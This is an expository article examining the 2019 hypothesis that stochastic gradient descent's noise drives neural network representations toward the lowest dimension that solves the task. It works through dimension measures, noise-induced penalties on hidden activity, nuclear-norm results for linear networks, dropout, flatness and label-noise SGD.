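# Does stochastic gradient descent push neural representations toward the lowest dimension that solves the task?

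## What does it mean to say that SGD lowers the dimension of a representation?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training artificial neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and language models. It adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, in many small steps, each based on a random handful of the training examples. Using only a handful per step saves computing time. Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* that the random sampling also removes, over many steps, the dimensions of the network's internal activity that the task does not need. Testing that proposal requires a definition of "dimension", and the literature has several, which can give different values for the same network.

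### A small classifier and its training

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and assigns it to one of several classes. Recanatesi and colleagues worked out their theory on a network with two layers of weights:

h = φ(W₁x),  ŷ = W₂h

Here x is the input written as a list of numbers, W₁ is a matrix of input weights, and φ is a simple function that acts on each number separately. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result h is the hidden representation of the input, with one number for each hidden unit. The readout W₂ turns h into the output ŷ, which has one number per class. With 200 hidden units, each photograph becomes a point in a 200-dimensional space, and a whole dataset becomes a cloud of points. "Hidden representation" also refers to this cloud, and the question here is about the cloud's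 dimension.

Some changes in the hidden activations don't affect the output. Suppose the network has a single output, ŷ = h₁ + h₂. Raising h₁ by one and lowering h₂ by one leaves ŷ unchanged, so the direction (1, −1) is task-irrelevant for this readout. Wide networks have many such directions. With 200 hidden units and ten outputs, there are at least 190 independent ones. A representation could lose its spread along all of them without changing the network's outputs.

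Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Recanatesi and colleagues use squared error. The target for each example is a vector y with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, and the loss adds up the squared differences between y and ŷ over the training set. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Each update moves the weights a little way against the gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

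new weights = old weights − η × gradient

SGD computes each gradient on a random subset of the training set, called a minibatch, whereas full-batch gradient descent uses the whole set. The batch size is the number of examples in the minibatch. Farrell (2020), one of the 2019 paper's two lead authors, notes in the doctoral thesis *Revealing structure in trained neural networks through dimensionality-based methods* that training on subsets can be more successful as well as faster.

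Estimating the gradient from a minibatch introduces an error. Suppose the training set has four examples whose losses have slopes of 1, 3, −2 and 2 with respect to some weight. The average over all four is 1, but a minibatch of the first two gives 2 and a minibatch of the last two gives 0. The differences from the full-batch value, +1 and −1, are the minibatch noise. The noise averages to zero over all six possible pairs, but nearly every individual update carries some of it. It is larger for smaller batches and disappears when the batch is the whole training set. A higher learning rate passes more of it into the weights.

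Weight decay is a separate technique that engineers often use in the same training run. It adds an explicit penalty on the size of the weights to the loss, so each update also multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one. The effect that Recanatesi and colleagues propose is implicit, meaning that nobody writes it into the loss. Implicit effects of this general kind do exist. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) describes SGD as tending towards flatter minima, settings of the weights around which the loss rises slowly, even when the loss contains no explicit penalty. But an experiment that combines SGD with weight decay cannot, by itself, show that SGD's noise caused a change in the representation.

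### Counting dimensions

Most measures of dimension start with the covariance matrix of the cloud. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the cloud's principal axes, and their sum, the trace, is the total variance, a measure of size. The rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. Farrell explains that the rank is nearly useless for real activity, because a tiny amount of random noise in every coordinate raises it to the number of coordinates or the number of data points, whichever is smaller.

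The participation ratio is a smoother count:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio never exceeds the rank, and it equals D when D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a tiny extra eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio. For example, eigenvalues of (1, 1, 0.01) give a rank of 3 and a participation ratio of about 2.02.

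Many small eigenvalues can still add up to raise the participation ratio. For example, a cloud with variance 1 along one axis has a participation ratio of 1, and adding a variance of 0.01 in each of 100 directions raises it to 3.9. Noise that spreads evenly over all directions pulls the ratio towards the full number of coordinates, a bias that *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) corrected for when measuring language models.

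The participation ratio depends on how evenly the variance is spread, and the total amount makes no difference to it. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, make this point in distinguishing networks that compress all directions in proportion from networks that compress some more than others. Two hidden units are enough to see it:

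| Eigenvalues | Trace (size) | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 5 | 25/17 ≈ 1.47 |
| (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 25/17 ≈ 1.47 |
| (4, 0.1) | 4.1 | 1.05 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1.80 |

Going from the top row to (2, 0.5) halves the variance in every direction and leaves the dimension unchanged. Going to (4, 0.1) shrinks the cloud less but removes most of its second dimension. Going to (2, 1) shrinks the cloud but raises its dimension, because only the variance along the longer axis falls. So compression, in the sense of a smaller spread, is not evidence of a lower dimension unless one also knows which directions shrank. This matters for the 2019 proposal because its mathematics concerns a penalty on size.

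Rank and participation ratio are both linear measures of how many straight axes the cloud needs. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a manifold, a surface that may be curved, whatever space it sits in. The standard example is a rolled-up sheet of paper, the "Swiss roll". A flat square sheet has equal variance along two axes and none along the third, so its participation ratio is 2. If the sheet is rolled up so that it spreads about equally along all three axes, the participation ratio rises to about 3. The intrinsic dimension is still 2, because two numbers, a distance along the paper and a height, locate any point on it. Recanatesi and colleagues add that a sheet of paper has three dimensions at the scale of its molecules, where it has thickness, and two only at larger scales. The dimension of real data also depends on scale.

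The 2019 paper reports intrinsic dimension, estimated from distances between points, whereas Farrell's thesis mainly uses the participation ratio. The two measures can move in opposite directions. *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations* (Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose participation ratio rose during training while its intrinsic dimension, if anything, fell. A claim that SGD "lowers the dimension" is therefore incomplete unless the measure is specified.

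### Why a classifier might need many dimensions, or few

A linear readout can separate two classes only if a flat boundary can be placed between them. Four points at the corners of a square can be divided between two classes in 16 ways, and a straight line can produce 14 of them. In the other two, each class is a pair of diagonally opposite corners. If the corners have coordinates 0 and 1, adding a third coordinate equal to the product of the first two lifts the corner (1, 1) off the page and leaves the others in place. A flat plane can then produce all 16 divisions.

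Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways a flat boundary can divide any number of points into two classes in any number of dimensions, provided the points have no accidental alignments. The result, now known as Cover's theorem, shows that the more dimensions the points occupy, the larger the share of all possible labellings a flat boundary can produce. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula for boundaries through the origin. With 40 points labelled at random, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 1,900 that such a boundary separates the two classes in 10 dimensions, exactly one half in 20, and about 1,899 in 1,900 in 30. The chance is always one half at two points per dimension, which Cover proposed as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

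This is the reason for a hidden layer to expand its representation. But random labels are the hardest case. In a real task, inputs with the same label tend to resemble one another, as photographs of cats do, so the task may need far fewer dimensions than the theorem suggests. Farrell also points out that bare separability is fragile, because if the points differ only slightly along the direction that separates them, the boundary has almost no margin and slightly different test examples fall on the wrong side. Spreading the points further along that direction widens the margin and raises the participation ratio, though the rank stays the same.

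Cover's report also gives a reason to prefer few dimensions, because a linear classifier then needs fewer training examples to determine the class of a new point. A new point is ambiguous if some linear boundaries that fit the training examples put it on one side and others put it on the other. For random labels in a large number of dimensions, Cover's counts imply that almost every new point is ambiguous until there are twice as many training examples as dimensions. After that the ambiguous share falls slowly, reaching one in ten at about 11 examples per dimension, or about 1,100 examples for a 100-dimensional representation and 11,000 for a 1,000-dimensional one. Cover did not account for the clustering of real classes or any help from the training algorithm, so these figures describe a worst case more than a working network.

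Recanatesi and colleagues made the same argument informally. A low-dimensional distribution reveals its structure in fewer samples, so weights that read from it should need fewer training examples to generalise, that is, to work on inputs outside the training set. They said they knew of no formal link between the dimension of a network's representations and its generalisation. Farrell adds that when points of the same class lie close together, the boundary can tilt a long way before it misclassifies any of them. This benefit may have little to do with dimension, though, because ten very tight clusters can still span nine dimensions.

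### The 2019 hypothesis, taken apart

Recanatesi and colleagues argue that training balances expansion and compression. The representation expands where the task requires separating classes. Elsewhere SGD compresses it, because noise in the weights acts on average like a penalty on hidden activity, including activity in task-irrelevant directions. They concluded that SGD drives the representation to be "as low-dimensional as possible without compromising task accuracy". Farrell, Recanatesi and colleagues later studied this balance in networks with feedback connections in *Gradient-based learning drives robust representations in recurrent neural networks* (2022).

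Recanatesi and colleagues refer to a minimal-dimensional manifold after describing an experiment on width. They doubled the number of units in the layers of an image classifier and found that the dimension of its representations hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the task sets the dimension. But the same would happen if the network always settled at twice the dimension it needed, so the result doesn't show that the dimension is minimal.

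The hypothesis combines three claims: training lowers the dimension of representations, SGD noise causes the reduction, and the reduction stops only at the lowest dimension that solves the task. Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others.

Whether training removes dimensions is a matter of measuring the same layer before and after, on the same inputs, with a measure that ignores overall size. Comparing early layers with late ones in a finished network will not do. Recanatesi and colleagues found that their networks had a pattern across layers before any training: fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit below, already tended to lower the local intrinsic dimension. Sample size matters too. Chun and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, the usual estimate of the participation ratio obeys approximately

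1/estimate ≈ 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(number of units) + 1/(true value)

A representation with a true dimension of 50 measures about 25 when sampled with 100 inputs and 100 units, and about 45 with 1,000 of each. Two studies of similar networks could therefore report quite different dimensions just because they sampled different numbers of inputs and units.

To test whether SGD's noise causes the drop in dimension, an experiment should change the noise and hold everything else fixed. Farrell compared the two extremes, batch size 1 and full-batch gradient descent, on the same task. If the full-batch network loses just as many dimensions, minibatch noise is not necessary for the reduction. However, it is hard to change only the noise. With 50,000 examples, one pass through the data gives 1,000 updates at a batch size of 50 but only one at full batch, so networks trained for the same number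 of passes receive very different numbers of updates. Experiments that inject noise by adding random numbers to the weights avoid this difficulty. They can show that some kind of noise lowers dimension, but not whether the noise SGD produces has the right size and direction to do the same.

Minimality is the most demanding of the three claims because it requires knowing the minimum independently. Even with ten classes, the minimum depends on what "solving the task" means. To reproduce the ten target vectors exactly, a linear readout needs a representation that spans at least nine dimensions. If the correct class only has to receive the largest output, two dimensions are enough, because the classes can be placed around a circle with each class's readout weights pointing at its own position. The minimums would be different again for intrinsic dimension, since a curve with intrinsic dimension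 1 can span all nine dimensions.

Another approach is to look for information in the representation that the task does not need. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) took networks whose weights already encoded colour and trained them with SGD on a task that did not require a full representation of colour. From some of these starting points, the networks solved the task but kept more colour information than it required. This counts against minimality as a general rule, but the experiment measured information, and a network can keep surplus information about colour without using an extra dimension.

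## How does noise in the weights penalise directions the task does not use?

Recanatesi and colleagues derive the penalty from a simplified model of SGD. Minibatch noise is correlated across weights, but they replace it with injected noise, adding an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance σ² to each readout weight. This simplification makes an exact calculation possible.

### From a noisy readout to a penalty on activity

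Take one training example with hidden representation h and target y, in a network with c outputs. The noise turns the readout W₂ into W₂ + σΞ, where Ξ is a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. Writing ‖v‖² for the sum of the squared entries of v, the squared error becomes

‖y − W₂h − σΞh‖² = ‖y − W₂h‖² − 2σ(y − W₂h)·Ξh + σ²‖Ξh‖²

Now average over the noise. The first term contains none, so it stays as it is. The middle term averages to zero, because every entry of Ξ does. For the last term, look at a single entry of Ξh, which has the form ξ₁h₁ + ξ₂h₂ + … . Its parts are independent and have variances h₁², h₂² and so on, so its average square is ‖h‖². There are c such entries, one per output, and the last term therefore averages cσ²‖h‖². Adding up over the training set gives the effective loss, meaning the training loss plus the penalty that the noise imposes on average:

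effective loss = task loss + cσ² Tr(C)

Here C is the matrix whose (j, k) entry is the sum of hⱼhₖ over all examples. Its trace, Tr(C), is the sum of the squared lengths of the hidden vectors.

The 2019 paper gives the penalty as σ²Tr(C), without the factor c, and Farrell's thesis repeats that form. The two versions agree for a single output, but with ten classes the correct penalty is ten times the printed one. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues, 2022) includes the factor in its derivation. The factor changes the strength of the penalty but not the rest of the argument.

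Noise in the weights penalises activity in directions that the readout ignores, because a noisy readout does not ignore them exactly. Suppose the readout is (1, 0), so the second hidden unit does not affect the output. Noise might change the readout to (1.1, −0.3). Any activity in the second unit then adds an error to the output, and the size of the error varies with each draw of noise. The only way to avoid that error on average is to keep the second unit inactive.

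### The best hidden vector for a fixed readout

Suppose training could set each hidden vector freely while the readout stayed fixed. Split h into a part inside the span of the readout's rows and a part h⊥ outside it. The output depends only on the first part, but the penalty counts both, since ‖h‖² is the sum of their squared lengths. So h⊥ costs cσ²‖h⊥‖² and gains nothing, and the best h⊥ is zero. Setting the derivative of the effective loss to zero gives the whole vector:

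h* = (W₂ᵀW₂ + cσ²I)⁻¹W₂ᵀy

For the readout (1, 0) with a target of 1 and σ² = 0.1, the loss is (1 − h₁)² + 0.1(h₁² + h₂²). The minimum is at h = (0.909, 0), where the loss is 0.091. The vector h = (1, 1) produces the right output but has a loss of 0.2, half of it from the second unit. The output at the minimum is slightly below the target because the penalty also shrinks useful activity.

Farrell analyses a single training step in a linear network with one output. Without noise, a gradient step moves the hidden vector only along the readout, so any irrelevant activity present at the start remains. Noise tilts the readout slightly differently at each step, so the updates also reach other directions. If the inputs have mean zero and variance σₓ² and the noise has variance σ², one step on average multiplies the activity outside the readout's direction by 1 − ησₓ²σ². With η = 0.01, σₓ² = 1 and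 σ² = 0.1, that factor is 0.999, so the irrelevant activity halves in about 690 steps. In this model, compression is much slower than learning the task.

### Linear units and ReLU units

Real networks cannot choose the hidden vector of each example separately, because the same input weights produce all of them. With linear units, h = W₁x, the problem still has a closed solution. Let the rows of X be the training inputs and the rows of Y their targets, and let B = YᵀX(XᵀX)† be the ordinary least-squares regression from inputs to targets, where † marks a pseudo-inverse. Then

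W₁ = (W₂ᵀW₂ + cσ²I)⁻¹W₂ᵀB

In effect, the first layer predicts the targets as well as a linear map can and then produces the best hidden vector for that prediction. Every hidden vector lies in the readout's span, so in a network with 200 hidden units and ten outputs, the representation has rank at most ten, however many dimensions it had before training.

Recanatesi and colleagues describe this W₁ as the unique minimiser, but it is unique only if the training inputs span the whole input space. With fewer examples than input dimensions, the effective loss doesn't constrain how W₁ maps input directions that never occur in training. The representation of the training set still loses its irrelevant part, but the representation of a new input could contain one.

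ReLU units can't produce negative activity, so some irrelevant activity remains. Suppose two hidden units have readout (1, −1) and the noise is very weak. To output 1, 0 and −1, linear units would use (0.5, −0.5), (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5), which lie on a line. ReLU units have to use (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1) instead. The first point equals (0.5, −0.5) plus (0.5, 0.5), and the readout ignores the second part. The three points no longer lie on a line, and their participation ratio is 1.6, compared with 1 for the linear units. Recanatesi and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU representations have more dimensions for this reason, and that stronger noise then lowers the dimension but worsens the fit to the data.

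### Shrinking activity can raise the dimension

The penalty removes activity outside the readout's span, but inside the span it can raise the dimension while it shrinks the cloud.

In an example with two hidden units and two outputs, the first unit connects to the first output with weight 1, and the second unit connects to the second output with weight 0.1. The two targets vary independently and by equal amounts. With almost no noise, the second unit has to be ten times as active as the first to make up for its weaker connection, so its variance is 100 times as large and the participation ratio is 1.02. If σ² rises to 0.05, so that cσ² = 0.1, the formula for h* gives each unit an activity of 0.909 times its target. The total variance falls from 101 to 1.65, while the participation ratio rises to 2.

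The network in this example trades a good fit for the smaller cloud, and its second output reaches only 9% of its target. Even so, the example shows that the 2019 argument supports only the removal of irrelevant directions and implies little about the dimension of what remains.

### What happens when the readout also learns

Both closed forms above treat the readout as fixed, but SGD trains it together with the input weights, so the network can lower the penalty by rescaling. Dividing all hidden activity by a number a and multiplying the readout by a leaves the output unchanged but divides the penalty by a². In the earlier example, the readout (1, 0) and hidden vector (1, 1) gave a penalty of 0.2. Scaling by a = 10 gives the readout (10, 0) and hidden vector (0.1, 0.1), with a penalty of 0.002. The irrelevant unit is still as active as the relevant one, and the shape of the cloud has not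 changed.

Increasing a brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. So when the readout can change, the effective loss no longer favours low-dimensional solutions over high-dimensional ones, and the claim about its unique minimum fails.

Gradient descent may still remove irrelevant activity, though, because it approaches the lowest value gradually. In the same two-unit example, suppose gradient descent adjusts both the hidden vector h and the readout w in very small steps. The task loss pushes h along w and w along h, which leaves the area of the parallelogram they span unchanged. The penalty pulls h towards zero, which shrinks the area exponentially. Since the task loss keeps the output w·h near 1, the angle between h and w must shrink towards zero. Starting from (1, 1) and (1, 0), which are 45 degrees apart, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and σ² = 0.1 reduce the angle to about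 8 degrees. The readout also grows during this time, but the hidden vector turns towards it faster than the two vectors rescale.

So the rescaling objection defeats the argument based on the minimum, which is the only one of the two that Recanatesi and colleagues made, but it leaves some room for an argument based on the path of training.

### Noise in both layers

A more complete repair is to add noise to the input weights as well. Farrell's text does mention noise in both layers, although the formula that follows perturbs only the readout. Orvieto and colleagues carry the calculation through for a linear network. Let both weight matrices receive independent noise, σE₁ and σE₂. The output for an input x is then

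(W₂ + σE₂)(W₁ + σE₁)x = W₂W₁x + σE₂W₁x + σW₂E₁x + σ²E₂E₁x

The second term on the right, cσ²‖W₁x‖², penalises activity, as before. The third, σ²‖W₂‖²‖x‖², penalises the size of the readout, where ‖W₂‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This third term prevents the network from escaping the activity penalty by rescaling. For an input of length 1, the readout (1, 0) with hidden vector (1, 1) now has a penalty of 0.3. Making the readout ten times larger and the hidden vector ten times smaller raises the penalty to about 10. The lowest penalty for an output of 1 is 0.2, which the network reaches when h and w are equal and have length 1, with no irrelevant activity.

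The last term adds σ⁴cN‖x‖² on average, where N is the number of hidden units. It contains no trained weights, so it does not move the minimum, but it grows with the width of the network. Orvieto and colleagues saw the effect of this growth in a small regression problem, where a linear network with 50 hidden units reached low values of the regularised loss under noise in all weights, but one with 300 did not. Perturbing one randomly chosen layer at a time, with twice the variance, gives the same average penalty without the extra term, and it worked at both widths.

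The remaining step is to ask which overall input–output maps the penalty favours. Call the map M = W₂W₁. Many pairs of weight matrices produce the same M, and training can settle on the cheapest. Suppose there are d inputs and they are isotropic, meaning uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1. The average penalty per example is then

σ²(c‖W₁‖² + d‖W₂‖²)

If M is a single number and the network has one hidden unit, the problem is to minimise w₁² + w₂² while keeping w₁w₂ = M. The answer is 2|M|, with two weights of equal size. The same thing happens along each axis of a larger matrix. Any matrix acts as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, and the stretch factors are its singular values. Their sum is the nuclear norm, written ‖M‖∗, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank. Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank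 matrix recovery*, build on a standard identity: over all ways of writing M as a product, half the summed squares of the two factors has ‖M‖∗ as its minimum. Allowing for the different numbers of inputs and outputs, the lowest penalty for a given map is

2σ²√(cd) ‖M‖∗

Orvieto and colleagues generalise this to correlated inputs by replacing M with the table of the network's outputs over the whole dataset.

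A penalty on the nuclear norm favours low rank. Suppose the ideal map has singular values of 3, 1 and 0.2, and σ²√(cd) = 0.3. The best compromise between the squared error and the penalty subtracts 0.3 from each singular value, stopping at zero. This leaves 2.7, 0.7 and 0, so the rank falls from three to two. A penalty on the squares of the singular values would shrink all three by the same factor and leave the rank at three.

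When the factorisation minimises the noise penalty, the hidden representation's variances are proportional to the singular values of M, and it has no variance in any other direction. In the example, its participation ratio falls from 1.76 under vanishing noise to 1.49. For a linear classifier with ten outputs and 200 hidden units, most of the reduction would come from eliminating variance in the unused directions, because M can't have a rank above ten.

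Unlike the 2019 argument, this result does not rely on a fixed readout to show that the penalty removes dimensions. But it does not fit the 2019 conclusion that compression stops before it harms accuracy, because the network in the example loses accuracy by dropping the third singular value, which belonged to the task. As the noise vanishes, the network regains both the third dimension and the lost accuracy.

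The map with the smallest nuclear norm does not always have the smallest rank. Suppose the data fix three entries of a 2 × 2 map, with 1 in the top left and 2 in both off-diagonal entries. Setting the last entry to 4 gives a rank of one and a nuclear norm of 5, while setting it to 1 lowers the nuclear norm to 4 but raises the rank to two.

All of this concerns linear networks. Orvieto and colleagues show that with ReLU units, noise in the input weights penalises a hidden unit's outgoing weights only on examples where the unit is active. The penalty no longer separates into one part per layer, and it doesn't reduce to a nuclear norm of a single map.

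### Dropout and flatness lead to related penalties

The nuclear norm also appears in work on other kinds of noise. Dropout is a common technique that switches off each hidden unit at random, with a fixed probability, at every update. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, analysed it in a two-layer linear network with isotropic inputs. If each unit stays on with probability θ, dropout adds the following penalty on average:

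λ(‖u₁‖²‖v₁‖² + ‖u₂‖²‖v₂‖² + …), with λ = (1 − θ)/θ

Here vᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i and uᵢ its outgoing weights. Multiplying one by a and dividing the other by a leaves the penalty unchanged, so rescaling cannot reduce it. This penalty also differs from the one for Gaussian noise in that a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero adds nothing to it, however active the unit is, because switching the unit off does not change the output.

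Mianjy and colleagues prove that, with dropout, every unit contributes equally to the map M at the global minimum, as measured by the product of the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors. The penalty then equals (λ/N)‖M‖∗², and the solution again lowers all singular values by the same amount and sets any that would become negative to zero. All the units stay in use, but their joint activity spans fewer dimensions. In simulations with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, SGD with dropout converged to the predicted optimum.

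The division by N makes dropout weaker in wide networks. With singular values of 3, 1 and 0.2 again, and half the units switched off at each update, the solution has rank two in a network of ten units and rank three in a network of 100. *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization* (2017) identifies the same problem, that a fixed dropout rate favours ever larger factorisations, and proposes a rate that depends on the width. The effect of Gaussian noise in both layers does not depend on width once the width-related extra term is removed.

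The other route is a preference for flat minima. The sharpness of a minimum is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In a network that fits its data exactly, weak independent noise of variance σ² in every weight raises the average loss by σ²/2 times the sharpness. In this setting, the flattest solution is therefore also the one with the smallest penalty from noise in both layers. The table compares the penalties for a two-layer linear network with isotropic inputs.

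| Source of the penalty | Average penalty per example | Lowest value for a given map M |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in the readout | cσ²‖W₁‖² | approaches 0 |
| Gaussian noise in both layers | σ²(c‖W₁‖² + d‖W₂‖²) | 2σ²√(cd) ‖M‖∗ |
| Dropout | λ × sum of ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖² | (λ/N) ‖M‖∗² |
| Sharpness | 2(c‖W₁‖² + d‖W₂‖²) | 4√(cd) ‖M‖∗ |

*The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result in the last row to linear networks with any number of layers L. Each label is a weighted sum of the entries of M. The paper assumes that the weights in these sums preserve the size of every rank-one matrix to within a small relative error, as random Gaussian weights do when there are enough labels. The lowest sharpness for a given M is then close to a constant times ‖M‖∗ raised to the power 2(L − 1)/L. This power rises from 1 for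 two layers towards 2 for very deep networks, but at every depth the flattest solution has nearly the smallest nuclear norm of all maps that fit the data.

Without the assumption about the data, the conclusion can fail. Gatmiry and colleagues give an example with a single label, equal to the sum of the diagonal entries of a symmetric M. With L layers, the sharpness depends on the sum of the singular values, each raised to the power 2(L − 1)/L. This is the nuclear norm for two layers, but it approaches the sum of squares as the network gets deeper, and the sum of squares does not favour low rank. For two layers and general data, Ding and colleagues find that the sharpness depends on the nuclear norm of M after its rows and columns are rescaled by matrices that depend on the data. They still prove that the flattest solutions recover a low-rank map exactly in several standard problems, given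 enough random measurements.

Whether flatness penalises unused directions also depends on how it is defined. The trace adds up the curvature in all directions, as independent noise does. *On the geometry of flat minima* (Josz, 2025) instead defines flatness by the largest variation of the loss around a point. For a two-layer factorisation of a matrix M, flatness in this sense requires only that the largest singular value of each factor equal the square root of the largest singular value of M. A network that copies two inputs into two hidden units and reads out only the first unit meets this condition, although the second unit is irrelevant to the output. By the trace, the same network is sharper than one that silences the second unit.

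Gatmiry and colleagues also ran simulations in which the true map was a 60 × 60 matrix of rank three. They trained networks of two to ten layers on 600 labels, some of them with label noise, meaning fresh random numbers added to the targets at every update. Earlier theory shows that, with small steps, this kind of noise leads SGD towards lower sharpness once it fits the data, and the networks trained with it converged to the smallest nuclear norm. SGD with minibatches alone also fitted the training labels almost perfectly, but its solutions had a much larger test loss.

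## Does the noise that SGD really makes have the same effect?

Label noise and minibatch noise had different effects in Gatmiry and colleagues' simulations. We can see how minibatch noise differs from the injected noise of the 2019 argument in a network with a single output. Its readout is r, and its loss on each example is e²/2, where the error e is the output minus the target. The gradient of this loss with respect to r is eh, where h is the hidden vector, so SGD with a batch size of 1 changes r by −ηeh.

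### The structure of minibatch noise

Suppose an example has hidden vector (2, 1) and error 0.5. An SGD step on that example with learning rate η changes the two readout weights by −η and −0.5η. These changes are correlated because one example produces both, whereas injected noise draws a separate number for each weight. The weight of the more active unit also changes more, and the weight of a unit with zero activation would not change at all. Halving the error would halve both changes.

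Minibatch noise stops if every error is zero, but it can continue at a minimum of the training loss where some errors remain. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1 for some weight, their average gradient is zero, but SGD still moves the weight when it draws either example alone.

Minibatch noise also has low rank. It is a combination of the individual examples' gradients, so in a single-output network with a million weights and 1,000 training examples, the noise spans at most 999 of the million dimensions. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (2021) points out that common simplified models of the noise leave out either its low rank or the fact that it disappears at zero loss.

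One such simplification assumes that the noise has the same shape as the Hessian. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) uses this approximation to argue that SGD escapes sharp minima faster than a method with equal noise in all directions. For the readout, the Hessian is the average of hhᵀ and the noise covariance is the average of e²hhᵀ, so the shapes agree if the size of the error e is unrelated to the hidden vector h, but they may differ otherwise. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) finds that the noise differs in strength and shape between kinds of minima, and that it generally contains a term proportional to the training loss.

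### Two steps of SGD

In Farrell's one-step calculation, a noisy readout shrinks irrelevant activity by a factor of 1 − ησₓ²σ². This happens whatever the sign of the noise, because the noise affects both the output error and the readout weight, and the gradient step depends on their product. Suppose the readout is (1, 0), the output is correct and the second unit has an activity of 1. If noise changes the readout to (1, 0.3), the output becomes 0.3 too high, and the gradient step lowers the second unit's activity to reduce it. If noise changes the readout to (1, −0.3), the output becomes 0.3 too low, and the gradient step again lowers the second unit's activity, which raises the output because the weight is negative.

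Farrell then replaces the injected noise with two real SGD steps at batch size 1. The first example changes the readout by −ηeh, which usually includes an irrelevant component. The second example changes the hidden representation through the updated readout.

The calculation assumes that the network is linear with one output and squared error, that SGD draws the two examples independently, and that the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance σₓ². It also assumes that the readout and the bias (a constant added to the hidden vector) are at equilibrium, so their average updates are zero, and that the learning rate is small enough to ignore terms in η⁴. To get a simple answer, Farrell also assumes that each hidden unit equals one input coordinate times a weight, and that the readout and the bias involve only one of the units. The derivation also relies on two conditions that Farrell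 does not list as assumptions: the target depends only on the input coordinate that the readout uses, and the coordinates are fully independent.

Under these conditions, two steps on average multiply the activity of an irrelevant unit with input weight w by

1 − η³σₓ⁴⟨e²⟩(w² + ‖r‖²)

where ⟨e²⟩ is the average squared error. One factor of η comes from the tilt of the readout, one from the change in the second example's error and one from the second update. The first step also changes the input weights, which adds the term ‖r‖². Farrell notes that the effect is weak for a single step and that a network that quickly reduces its error may compress less.

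With η = 0.01 and the other quantities equal to 1, the factor is 0.999998. Halving the irrelevant activity would take about 350,000 two-step rounds, or 700,000 updates, if the error and the factor stayed constant. It would take about 460,000 rounds if the factor changed as w fell.

This rate is too slow for continuous training, because the calculation starts every round with a perfectly aligned readout. In a real run, the tilt from one update lasts for many more. Suppose an irrelevant unit has input weight w, input x and readout weight q. One update changes w to w − ηeqx and q to q − ηewx. When both are squared and subtracted, the cross terms cancel, leaving

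new (w² − q²) = old (w² − q²) × (1 − η²e²x²)

The task loss keeps q close to zero, so with the same numbers w² shrinks by about one part in 10,000 per update, and the irrelevant activity halves in about 14,000 updates instead of 700,000. The effect of minibatch noise is therefore of order η² per update, but it still depends on the squared error.

### Label noise keeps the error alive

Much of the theory avoids the problem of a vanishing error by adding label noise to the targets. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied what this noise does after a network has fitted its original targets exactly. Usually many settings of the weights fit them. Blanc and colleagues prove that SGD with label noise remains near such a setting only if it is a local minimum, among all the settings that fit, of

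average over examples of ‖gradient of the output with respect to all weights‖²

The gradient of the output with respect to the readout is h, so the readout contributes the average of ‖h‖², which is Tr(C) divided by the number of examples. This is the 2019 penalty on hidden activity, but here it follows from how SGD behaves, without adding random numbers to the weights. In a linear network, the input weights contribute ‖r‖² times the average of ‖x‖², so rescaling cannot remove the penalty. For an exact fit and a loss of e²/2, the two contributions add up to the sharpness.

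Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, worked out the strength of the effect. If the label noise has variance s² and the batch size is B, SGD that starts near an exact fit comes close to a stationary point of

training loss + (ηs²/B) × R

where R approaches a quarter of the sharpness as the learning rate falls. At larger learning rates, R penalises the sharpest directions more than in proportion. A stationary point may be only a local minimum, so the theorem does not guarantee the flattest solution.

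The analysis by Damian and colleagues also gives some support to the 2019 simplification. Label noise disturbs the weights more in steep directions, but the loss also pulls them back more strongly in those directions. At small learning rates the two effects cancel, and the weights fluctuate with a variance of about ηs²/(2B) in every direction that affects the training outputs, including the readout weight of any active unit, relevant or not. Label noise therefore acts much like injected noise, except that the learning rate, the batch size and the label noise determine σ². With η = 0.01, s² = 1 and B = 1, σ² is 0.005. Farrell's one-step formula then gives a half-life of about 14,000 updates, as in the calculation above.

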